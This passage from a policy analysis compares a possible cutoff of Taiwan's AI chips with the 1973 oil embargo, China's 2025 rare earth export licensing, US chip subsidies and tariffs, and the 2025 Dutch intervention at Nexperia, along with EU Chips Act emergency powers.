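The Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act was due to expire on February 28, 1975, almost a year after the embargo ended, but Congress extended it repeatedly. When Ford signed another extension in 1975, he complained that a majority in Congress had "temporized far too long" on energy (Ford, 1975, *Remarks Upon Signing the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of 1975*). That December, Congress required price controls on domestic crude until June 1979 and let the president continue them until September 1981.

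The December law also expanded the president's powers. It let him order refineries to change what they made, ban hoarding, and make the government the country's only oil importer, though no president used that last power. The government gradually lifted controls on most refined products. President Carter began phasing out price controls on crude in 1979, and President Reagan ended nearly all the remaining controls on January 28, 1981, more than seven years after the emergency program began in response to an embargo that lasted five months.

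The controls were hard to end partly because of how the 1973 act was written. To exempt a fuel, the president had to find that there was no shortage of it and give either house of Congress a chance to object. He could exempt only one fuel at a time, for up to 90 days. Another reason is that some groups benefited from the controls. In December 1980, the cheapest category of controlled crude still sold for about $27 a barrel below the world price. After Reagan ordered an end to the controls, nine members of Congress, three states, five labor unions and six consumer groups went to court to restore them, but the judge refused.

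The embargo also produced industrial policy, which is step 2. On November 7, 1973, Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan for the country to supply all its own energy by 1980. Nine days later he signed a law authorizing the Alaska oil pipeline. The *Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (1975) created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, government storage for up to a billion barrels of oil, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 138*. In 1980 Congress added aid for synthetic fuels to the DPA. An emergency speed limit of 55 miles per hour lasted until 1995, according to Annenberg Classroom's *OPEC Oil Embargo Causes Energy Crisis*.

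Washington wanted companies to produce more oil at home but limited what they could charge for it, so the two policies worked against each other. In 1981 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that apart from the growing oil reserve, the country was no better prepared for a cutoff than it had been in 1973. A government can therefore combine emergency allocation with long-term investment and carry out both badly.

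### Are AI chips enough like oil?

The strongest reason to expect a slower response to a chip cutoff than to the oil embargo is that chips keep working, while oil is used up. Lindahl feared that the embargo could affect about 18% of American oil demand, and a country with 18% less oil has to cut back on what it was already doing. AI developers could face a shortfall of similar size about three months into a chip cutoff, but only relative to the growth they had planned. They would still have slightly more compute than when the cutoff began.

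Chips are more vulnerable than oil in another respect. The world lost at most 7.5% of its oil in 1973, and American buyers could look for replacements in Nigeria, Iran or Indonesia. A full cutoff of Taiwan would remove a far larger share of new AI chips, and buyers would have no comparable group of other sellers. A chip reserve would also be harder to maintain than an oil reserve, because a chip stored for five years is obsolete.

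A chip shortage would be less visible to voters than the fuel shortage of 1973, which drivers in every congressional district noticed at the pump. Few voters buy AI chips, though many could notice if a chatbot became slower or more expensive. But independent fuel dealers and refiners also wanted allocation in 1973, and the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act protected them. AI startups, universities and smaller cloud companies would be in a similar position, because they would have to bid against Google and Microsoft for the remaining chips. They could give Congress a reason to act even if most voters never noticed a shortage.

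A chip program would be far easier to run than the fuel program was. The energy agencies had to write rules for refiners, wholesalers and filling stations in a market that used more than 17 million barrels a day. For AI, officials could reach much of the market through Nvidia, a few other chip designers and the largest cloud companies. That makes both an order and a private arrangement more practical, so Washington might never need a public law. Every decision would also be more contentious, because officials would be favoring one of five rival developers rather than giving every wholesaler 90% of its usual supply.

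Past purchases would be a poor basis for dividing chips. The oil rules used 1972 as the base year, which was tolerable in early 1974 because fuel use had changed fairly little, but AI developers grow much faster. Suppose two developers bought the same number of chips last year, and one has since quadrupled its compute while the other has doubled it. A rule based on last year's purchases would give them equal shares of new chips, although one is now twice as large. Officials would probably have to judge whose work mattered more, a judgment that officials using the 1973 formula had largely avoided.

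The DPA's ban on price controls would also rule out price ceilings. Without ceilings, chip buyers would be spared the equivalent of gasoline lines, but a seller could charge an unwanted customer a prohibitive price, the loophole that worried Congress in 1973. The Commerce Department's rules bar sellers from charging more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, but allocating chips among civilian companies would need a similar rule.

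The bill now before Congress to renew the DPA would limit how long the government could control civilian distribution, but the 1973 act also had a time limit, of about 15 months. If allocation gave some companies chips they could not otherwise get, they would have good reason to ask Congress for another extension.

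## Subsidies, tariffs and ownership stakes as the answer to supply threats

In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth magnets, and some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan stopped work. The US government bargained with Beijing over tariffs and put public money into an American mining company. It does not appear to have rationed the remaining magnets the way it rationed oil in 1974. The episode is the best recent evidence that a cutoff of Taiwan's chips short of war would bring more industrial policy and nothing stronger.

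### Licenses for magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals whose most valuable use is in powerful magnets for motors, missiles and data center equipment. In 2024 China mined about 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the main type of magnet, according to the International Energy Agency commentary *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025).

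On April 4, 2025, as one of its responses to new American tariffs, China began requiring a license to export seven rare earth metals and magnets containing them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Shepardson's *US Auto Plants Shut Down on Reduced China Rare-Earth Shipments* reports that some applications ran to hundreds of pages and that China's magnet exports halved in April. By June, Chinese officials had apparently approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications, according to *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths*, a statement from CLEPA, which represents Europe's car parts makers. Procedures differed between provinces, and some applicants had to reveal trade secrets.

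For a week in May, Ford closed the Chicago factory that makes its Explorer. Suzuki stopped making certain models, and several European parts plants shut down (Fortune, 2025).

In May, Washington and Beijing agreed to temporarily lower their tariffs and ease other trade restrictions, though Trump soon accused China of breaking the deal. In early June, China gave temporary licenses to suppliers of the three largest American carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Ford Struggles With Supply of Rare Earth Magnets, CEO Says* (2025). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, still described the supply as "hand-to-mouth" that month. Exports then recovered, so the worst of the shortage lasted about two months.

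China went much further on October 9. It added five metals to the list, including holmium, which magnet makers had been adopting to replace the metals restricted in April. It also planned to require a license, from December 1, for goods made anywhere in the world if certain Chinese materials accounted for more than 0.1% of their value. Chips and data centers were among the industries at risk. Carmakers were also short of simple chips that month because China had banned exports by the chipmaker Nexperia.

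In November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, before the worldwide requirement took effect. In November 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension never covered the April licensing system, which is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

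### Tightening without an announcement

A licensing office can change how much leaves the country without changing any rule. At one point in 2025, China granted a large share of Europe's urgent export license applications within ten days, according to CLEPA's *Progress in export license processing*. Approvals slowed again two months after a July summit between China and the European Union. A European business chamber in China said officials had approved fewer than a quarter of the roughly 140 applications it was involved with, StratNews Global reported. Yet customs data showed that magnet exports had soared since June.

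The total can rise while some companies are still waiting. It was hard for outsiders to tell whether Beijing was putting pressure on Europe or its officials were behind with the paperwork. Some companies began applying before they needed the magnets.

The customs declaration in the CSIS quarantine scenarios would give China similar control. Chinese officials could approve a gas tanker bound for Taiwan within a day, then take ten days to approve another the following week. Each delay might seem too small to justify a government order to Nvidia or OpenAI.

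The rare earth dispute is a weaker guide to how a quarantine would end. In 2025 Beijing and Washington could trade magnets for tariff cuts. In a quarantine, Beijing would probably want concessions over Taiwan's status, which Washington would find much harder to give. The shortage could therefore last longer than two months, and the 2025 dispute doesn't show what American officials would do if no bargain were available.

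Beijing could also slow magnet licenses during a quarantine. American carmakers and arms manufacturers would then run short of magnets, and Washington might hesitate to impose sanctions over Taiwan. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that full enforcement of China's controls would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. These figures are the value of goods that depend on rare earths, so the actual loss would be smaller if companies found substitutes or China granted some licenses.

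### The Pentagon buys into a mine

The main American response came on July 10, 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the only company mining rare earths in the United States. The shares and a warrant to buy more would give the Pentagon about 15% of the company and could make it the largest shareholder, according to Mining Weekly (2025). The deal also guarantees, for ten years, a buyer for all the magnets from a planned factory.

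The price floor is the most unusual part. For ten years, the Pentagon guarantees MP at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth ingredient in the strongest magnets. If the market price were $70, the government would pay the other $40. Without this guarantee, investors might fear that cheap Chinese supplies would push prices below what an American mine needs to survive. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) report in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* that MP's share price doubled after the announcement. They think the expansion could meet domestic defense needs for the foreseeable future.

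All of this is step 2 on the scale of government control, as is the financing available under Title III of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon took on much of MP's commercial risk but did not order it to give any customer priority.

The deal did nothing to end the 2025 shortage. Chinese exports were already recovering when the Pentagon signed it, because Beijing had issued more licenses. The price floor doesn't cover dysprosium and terbium, two of the metals China restricted in April. New mines take about eight years on average, according to the IEA, and even with planned expansions, existing producers outside China would meet less than 20% of magnet demand outside China in 2035.

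Long-term efforts can still work. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government worked with manufacturers to use less of them, and the country's demand is now 30% lower than it was then.

### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

American officials were worried about Taiwan's chips well before the rare earth dispute. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan urged chip executives to study their dependence on the island. The industry's trade association hired the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated in a confidential report that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11%, Mickle reports. That would be twice the fall in the 2008 recession.

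*Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) cites estimates for other events, from an industry study of a one-year stoppage at Taiwan's foundries and a RAND study of a war between the United States and China.

| Event | Estimated loss | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips from Taiwan stop | 11% of American output ($2.5 trillion) and 16% of China's ($2.8 trillion) | Mickle |
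| Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion in revenue for electronics makers worldwide | McCallion |
| Conflict over Taiwan | More than $10 trillion worldwide | Mickle |
| One year of severe war between the United States and China | 5–10% of American output and 25–35% of China's | McCallion |

The $490 billion figure counts only lost sales of electronic devices, which is probably the main reason it is so much lower than McKinsey's figures for whole economies. McKinsey's estimate is hard to check because the companies that commissioned the report kept it confidential. Those companies had an interest in federal subsidies, but since they did not publish the report, it was not simply a lobbying document.

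None of these estimates covers a short quarantine. A week of delayed shipments would cost a tiny fraction of 11%, since companies could draw on their inventories.

AI would suffer only part of the damage. Taiwan also makes a third of the basic chips in products such as cars, tractors, cell towers and pacemakers. Carmakers and hospitals would probably ask for government help as early as AI developers, and with more public sympathy. If Washington began allocating chips, it might start with the basic ones and leave AI processors to the market.

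### Briefings, subsidies and tariffs

U.S. officials first tried persuasion. At the classified briefing in the fall of 2021, they told chip executives that a blockade or invasion could halt production in Taiwan. The executives had already seen much of this in the press, and they questioned why Xi would damage China's own economy. In July 2023, the heads of the CIA and national intelligence briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open", but the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips.

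By then the government was also subsidizing chip factories through the CHIPS Act of August 2022, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung promised to build or expand plants in the United States. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expected these plants to give the country a fifth of the world's advanced chip capacity by 2030. But Intel and Samsung couldn't find the customers their grants required, and the government cut those grants by a combined $2.3 billion.

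Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and preferred tariffs. In January 2025 Howard Lutnick, his choice for commerce secretary, told TSMC it could either invest in Intel and run Intel's factories or build more of its own in the United States. TSMC chose to build, and Nvidia, which also faced the threat of tariffs, agreed to buy more chips from Arizona. Lutnick later threatened Taiwan with tariffs too, and the resulting trade deal spares Taiwanese chip companies some tariffs if they plan to produce in the United States.

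The US government's stake in Intel grew out of Trump's demand in August 2025 that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past business ties to China. Trump met Tan days later and suggested that Intel give the government a 10% stake. In return for the stake, Intel received money it had already been promised under the CHIPS Act and no longer had to meet the financial benchmarks attached to it, so the government gave up some of its control over how Intel earned the grant.

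*TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC's newest pledge, made in July 2026, will pay for packaging facilities and at least four more chip plants. The table lists the main sums.

| Date | Measure | Sum | Who provides it | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | CHIPS Act | $50 billion | US government | Mickle |
| July 2025 | Stake in MP Materials | $400 million | Pentagon | Mining Weekly |
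| August 2025 | 10% of Intel | $8.9 billion, already promised | US government | Mickle |
| By February 2026 | Trade deal: new investment | $150 billion | Taiwanese companies | Mickle |
| By February 2026 | Trade deal: credit guarantees | $250 billion | Taiwan | Mickle |
| July 2026 | TSMC's latest Arizona pledge | $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion | TSMC | James |

Some of these sums may overlap, since TSMC's July pledge could count toward the $150 billion in the trade deal. TSMC and the White House also disagree about the total for Arizona. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix on December 4, 2026, Trump said TSMC's investment had reached $365 billion. TSMC replied that the total was still $265 billion and that its chairman had been referring to the July pledge, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House repeated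 the higher figure, but TSMC is in a better position to know what it plans to spend.

Private companies are providing much of this money, so they control much of the timing. If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC could delay a plant, and a tariff threat would be a clumsy way to speed up construction.

### Why companies were slow to move

Chips made in the United States cost over 25% more than Taiwanese ones, according to industry executives, and were a generation behind. Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, so companies that wanted the best processors had to keep buying from Taiwan. Intel and Samsung had fallen too far behind TSMC to be an easy alternative.

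Competition made the problem worse. A company that bought American chips would pay more every year than rivals that didn't, for protection against an event that might never happen. If it did happen, a company without that protection would suffer alongside its rivals. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told the New York Times that executives reason, "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". Chipmakers would not build plants without customers.

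A tariff on all imported chips addresses this better than a briefing does, because it makes every company pay more for chips from Taiwan, so a company that buys from Arizona is no longer at a disadvantage. The companies' customers still bear the cost, though, and a tariff can't create new factories.

By February 2026 the industry was on track to spend $200 billion on American chip plants through 2030, enough to raise the country's capacity by half. The American share of world production would still be only about 10% in 2030, roughly the same as in 2020, because other countries are building plants too. TSMC has since added its July pledge, but few of the plants it covers are likely to be running by 2030.

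### A plant takes years and a quarantine may last weeks

TSMC needed about four years to bring its first Arizona factory, announced in 2020, to volume production. If a quarantine began next week and Congress immediately paid for another factory, that factory might produce its first chips around 2030.

Replacing Taiwan entirely would take longer. The industry study that McCallion cites estimated a minimum of three years and $350 billion. That estimate now looks too low, because TSMC has pledged about three-quarters of that sum for Arizona alone, while Lutnick's goal is to bring only 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States.

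The delay would matter little in a two-week quarantine, because AI developers would lose almost nothing. Congress could reasonably respond by passing a larger subsidy law after the Chinese ships left. In a six-month cutoff, developers could have about a third less compute than planned, and no new plant could help them in time.

Government spending works faster when it buys something that already exists. The government could rent computing power for the Pentagon, pay a premium for chips already in American warehouses or subsidize insurance for ships and aircraft serving Taiwan. Taiwan's state companies similarly outbid other buyers for gas during the Hormuz closure. These measures are still industrial policy, so a president could get through the first months of a cutoff without giving any company a binding order. This works until the government needs more computing power than companies are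 willing to sell, or until the companies that lose out persuade Congress that the bidding is unfair.

A reserve can also help within weeks. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million, which is very cheap for the protection it would give. AI chips go out of date too fast for the same approach.

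### Is the chip risk overstated?

McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that the danger to chips is no reason to defend Taiwan. McCallion's case rests in part on the claim that China could not run TSMC's factories after an invasion, because they depend on equipment and materials from the United States and its allies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Pham and Scholten (2026) go further in *The Chain of Peace*, arguing that this network of suppliers deters China more than TSMC does by itself.

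These are strong arguments against an invasion to seize the factories, but they say much less about a quarantine, which would capture nothing.

McCallion accepts that a cutoff would do widespread damage but thinks a war would be far worse. McCallion argues that if economic costs can deter Beijing, it will probably wait until it can make its own chips. If they can't, a threat to the chip supply won't stop it. An American military buildup might encourage China to attack before its chances worsened. McCallion would rather ease tensions and use the time to build chip plants elsewhere, and therefore sees industrial policy as the right answer to the chip problem.

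McCallion's comparison holds up even though McKinsey's estimate of the loss from a chip cutoff, 11%, is larger than the 5–10% that RAND estimated for a year of severe war. RAND's study dates from 2016, and a war over Taiwan would almost certainly cut off the chips as well. The United States would then suffer both losses, along with the deaths and the risk of nuclear escalation.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, welcomes TSMC's Arizona plants but worries that the investment could come to look like "a large bribe" meant to secure American protection. Goldstein argues that guarding TSMC's factories in Taiwan can't justify military intervention.

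The main reply is that the chips have become more important since McCallion wrote in October 2022. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the American lead in AI is narrow and rests largely on access to Taiwan's chips. American export controls have already caused a shortage at Chinese companies. By August 2025 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had delayed a model for lack of computing power, and the head of Huawei's cloud business had admitted that the country's supply was limited. American developers would start from a much stronger position, but a long cutoff could slow them too.

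This increases the harm from losing the chips without reducing the harm a war would do, but it weakens the claim that industrial policy would be enough. If chips stopped arriving before the new plants were ready, a president who had decided not to fight for them would still have to decide whether to let the market allocate the remaining supply.

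## The Dutch takeover of Nexperia and China's export ban

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take veto power over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. This went well beyond subsidies, although the Netherlands was at peace and the chips were still arriving. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, belongs to China's Wingtech and makes more than 110 billion simple chips a year for cars and consumer electronics. Four days after the minister acted, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and some customers eventually had to stop production.

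### A veto over the company's decisions

Wingtech, which Zhang Xuezheng controls, bought a majority of Nexperia in 2019. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a list of companies that face export restrictions. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang remained Nexperia's chief executive, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

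The immediate reason for the order was more specific, according to the timeline Karremans (2025) gave parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*. On September 18 the ministry received the first reports that money, technology and intellectual property were moving from Nexperia to a foreign company largely owned by Zhang. Plans to close or greatly shrink Nexperia's European sites were also well advanced. Karremans decided in principle on September 25 and issued the order five days later. It stayed secret until October 12, when news of it leaked.

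*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), an October 14 letter to parliament, states that the minister acted without instructions from any other country. The June warning makes some American influence plausible, but the alleged transfers would have been reason enough to act.

For up to a year, Nexperia needed government approval for strategic decisions such as moving parts of the company or dismissing executives, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The minister could block or reverse a decision that might harm the company's future in Europe, as the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains. Ordinary production could continue.

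Whether this was a takeover is disputed. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* says the government announced that it had effectively taken control. In a letter of November 19, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs called such reports incorrect and said the order made the state only a supervisor. The order was a mild form of step 5 on the five-step scale. It was binding and limited how the company could be run, but the government did not choose Nexperia's products or customers, and it is unclear whether the minister ever blocked a decision.

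### A law for emergencies that are only conceivable

The Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the official text of the Goods Availability Act as first passed, was written for war, the threat of war and related exceptional circumstances. A minister who thought it necessary to keep goods available could forbid their holders to alter, move or process them without written permission. The state had to compensate holders for any damage. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed risked two years in prison.

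The law now refers to preparing for emergencies instead of war. When members of parliament asked which emergency justified the order, the minister, Karremans, answered that a serious threat to economic security can count as one, and that no specific emergency has to be in sight as long as one is conceivable (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025). That test is much easier to meet than the two findings an American president must make before dividing scarce goods among civilians. Even so, no minister had used the law since 1952 (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

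The low bar allowed the order to come before any shortage. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. Karremans argued that this arrangement protected Europe because the Asian plants needed European wafers, just as Europe needed Asian packaging. If wafer production left Europe too, Europe would depend entirely on other countries for these chips. The order was meant to prevent a shortage that might have come years later.

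### How the order helped cause a shortage

On October 1 several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang almost at once. After a hearing the following week, it kept the suspension in place, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. The ministry says this case was legally separate from the order, although the state joined it as an interested party. Wingtech later objected that the first rulings came "in a single day" without judges hearing its side, Just Auto reported.

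China's measure took effect on October 4. The Dutch letters describe the measure, usually called an export ban, as a license requirement for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites, similar to the one China already used for rare earth magnets. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025). Companies did not know how to get a license or how long it would take. Customers ran short of chips, and some production lines stopped.

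Karremans told the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that the order was part of the reason for China's restrictions. Beijing had other grievances with Western trade policy that month, so it might have restricted some chipmaker's exports anyway. But it chose Nexperia, four days after the order.

A split within the company then made the shortage worse. Its Chinese units stopped following instructions from head office in Nijmegen and refused to pay for wafers, so in late October head office stopped supplying them with wafers. As a result, even a customer with a Chinese export license could be unable to get chips.

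Washington and Beijing settled much of the matter. On November 1 the White House announced that China would let exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days, saying that China seemed to be approving exports and that Nexperia showed no sign of repeating the earlier conduct. The company still had to tell the government if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. On November 27, in an open letter to its Chinese managers, Nexperia (2025) wrote that customers were "still reporting imminent production stoppages."

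Karremans maintains that without the order, Europe would soon have lost its last capacity to make this kind of chip. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its February 2026 ruling, supports part of that account. The judges found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, dropped agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. They did not consider whether the minister was right to intervene. It remains uncertain how soon the European plants would have closed, but the shortage began within weeks of the order. When asked whether the government had expected disruption from China, Karremans said it had considered the possible consequences, but he would not go into detail.

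### Control of head office, but not of the factories

The order was supposed to cover all of Nexperia's plants, and Karremans wrote that regular production and exports could, and even had to, continue at every one. The 1952 law also lets a minister name a place outside the Netherlands where the holder has to comply. So on paper, the Dutch government had told the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, to keep shipping chips.

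A Dutch minister has no inspectors in Dongguan and can't send police to Nexperia's plant there. Even for the factories in Germany and Britain, the ministry contacted both governments early on to arrange supervision of its order. China issued its own order instead of helping to supervise the Dutch one, and the managers in Dongguan had to follow Chinese law.

Head office had an owner's legal rights over the Chinese unit, but local managers controlled its buildings, workers and corporate seals, which Chinese companies stamp on documents to make them binding. Nexperia accused the managers of misusing the seals and opening unauthorized bank accounts that customers were told to pay into. The Chinese unit also made its distributors pay in yuan.

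Wafers were head office's main leverage. Withholding them hurt the Dongguan plant but also gave it a strong reason to find other suppliers, and it began looking before the end of 2025. By September 2026 the Chinese business had gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Meanwhile, Nexperia has been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. The mutual dependence that Karremans wanted to preserve is therefore disappearing, although the wafer plants are still in Europe.

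The two halves are now fighting in court. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia, and in August the court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

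On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia are now asking investors whether they want a stake. Wingtech claims these officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide the company but say the Chinese subsidiaries are already separate in practice.

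Control of the head office was still valuable. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, probably in large part because it could no longer count Nexperia's sales as its own. The Dutch court took away Wingtech's votes without paying for the shares, but it could not get any more chips shipped from Dongguan.

### An American order and a plant in Taiwan

Like Nexperia's European plants, TSMC's Arizona factory depends on packaging in Asia, so an American order to make more AI processors in Arizona would not by itself yield finished chips. If the order went to Nvidia, its headquarters would have even less control over a plant in Taiwan than Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen had over the Dongguan plant, because Nvidia doesn't own the plant in Taiwan.

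The Nexperia case is only partly comparable to a quarantine of Taiwan. Nexperia's Chinese managers defied their head office, whereas TSMC would want to sell its chips and Taiwan's government would want to keep friendly countries supplied. In a quarantine, fuel shortages, airlines afraid to fly or Chinese ships would hold up supply, and an order from Washington would not remove these obstacles.

Nexperia is a closer match for a dispute over Chinese export permits. Suppose Beijing demanded a permit for advanced chips leaving Taiwan and Washington forbade American companies to apply. Many of those companies also have suppliers or factories in mainland China, where Beijing could impose a license requirement in a day. If it did, the American order would have spread the shortage to goods unrelated to Taiwan.

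Officials considering an early order would have to allow for a reaction like China's export ban. In 2025 the Dutch government acted quickly and in secret so that Zhang would not have time to complete the transfers, but its action gave Beijing a reason to retaliate before customers had built up stocks. An order in the first days of a quarantine could similarly lead China to tighten a customs operation that it had planned to wind down after a week.

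Still, Karremans's order is direct evidence that a government at peace will take binding control of a chipmaker's decisions based on a forecast. It is weaker evidence that a US president would do the same to Nvidia or OpenAI. The Dutch case involved one company with a foreign owner and a chief executive suspected of stripping its assets. A president facing a shortage caused by China would have no such complaint against an American AI developer.

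### The EU's crisis stage

The European Union has its own emergency powers over chips under the Chips Act of 2023. The Council, which represents the member governments, can activate a "crisis stage" for up to a year if the European Commission proposes it. It can do so only when serious disruptions are causing significant shortages that keep essential products from critical sectors such as health, energy or defense.

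Once the Council has declared a crisis, the Commission can require companies in the chip supply chain to report their production capacity and main disruptions (step 3 on the scale). It can also issue priority orders (step 4), which override a plant's existing contracts. These orders bind chip plants that have special status under the act, or that accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public money. The Commission can also buy chips for member states that ask it to.

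The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage over either Nexperia or Hormuz. Karremans's letters describe almost daily talks with other governments and close contact with the Commission, but they do not mention activation. Chips kept arriving during the Hormuz closure, so the test for activating the crisis stage would have been hard to meet.

Priority orders would have done little for Nexperia's customers, because its European plants were working normally and had wafers to sell. The missing step was packaging in China. The Commission might also have been unable to give Nexperia such an order, because Germany had excluded the company from subsidy programs.

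In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement law known as Chips Act 2.0 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Its impact assessment lists insufficient crisis readiness as a core problem, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that a draft seen before publication included a request for companies to share information more proactively and a more structured process for activating emergency measures. Priority orders would still go to publicly subsidized plants. The EU's institutions hope to adopt the law by mid-2027.

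The biggest difference between EU and Dutch law would remain under the new law. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Commission could use information requests, priority orders and common purchasing only if a semiconductor crisis already existed. A Dutch minister would only have to find an emergency conceivable. In the first weeks of a quarantine, while European companies still had stocks, the Commission would probably have to wait.

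| Power | Whom it binds | Does it reach AI developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch order under the 1952 law | Whoever holds the goods | Possibly |
| EU information request | Companies in the chip supply chain | Perhaps those that design chips |
| EU priority order | Mainly subsidized chip plants in the EU | No |
| EU common purchasing | No company | No |

The EU's powers therefore apply to chipmakers. An AI developer might benefit from a priority order as a customer, since the critical sectors include digital infrastructure, but the Commission could not use the act to tell the developer which models to train or whose work to run. European plants also could not supply the developer with many AI processors. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), and the subsidized plant TSMC is building in Dresden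 is mainly for car and industrial chips.

The Dutch law might reach further. The 1952 text defines goods as all things, whether or not they are movable or tangible, and the Nexperia order covered intellectual property and know-how as well as machines. Under that definition, a minister could try to stop a data center near Amsterdam from sending its AI chips abroad, or a Dutch developer from transferring a model. But the largest AI developers are American, and an order served on one of their Dutch subsidiaries would be as hard to enforce in California as Karremans's order was in Dongguan.
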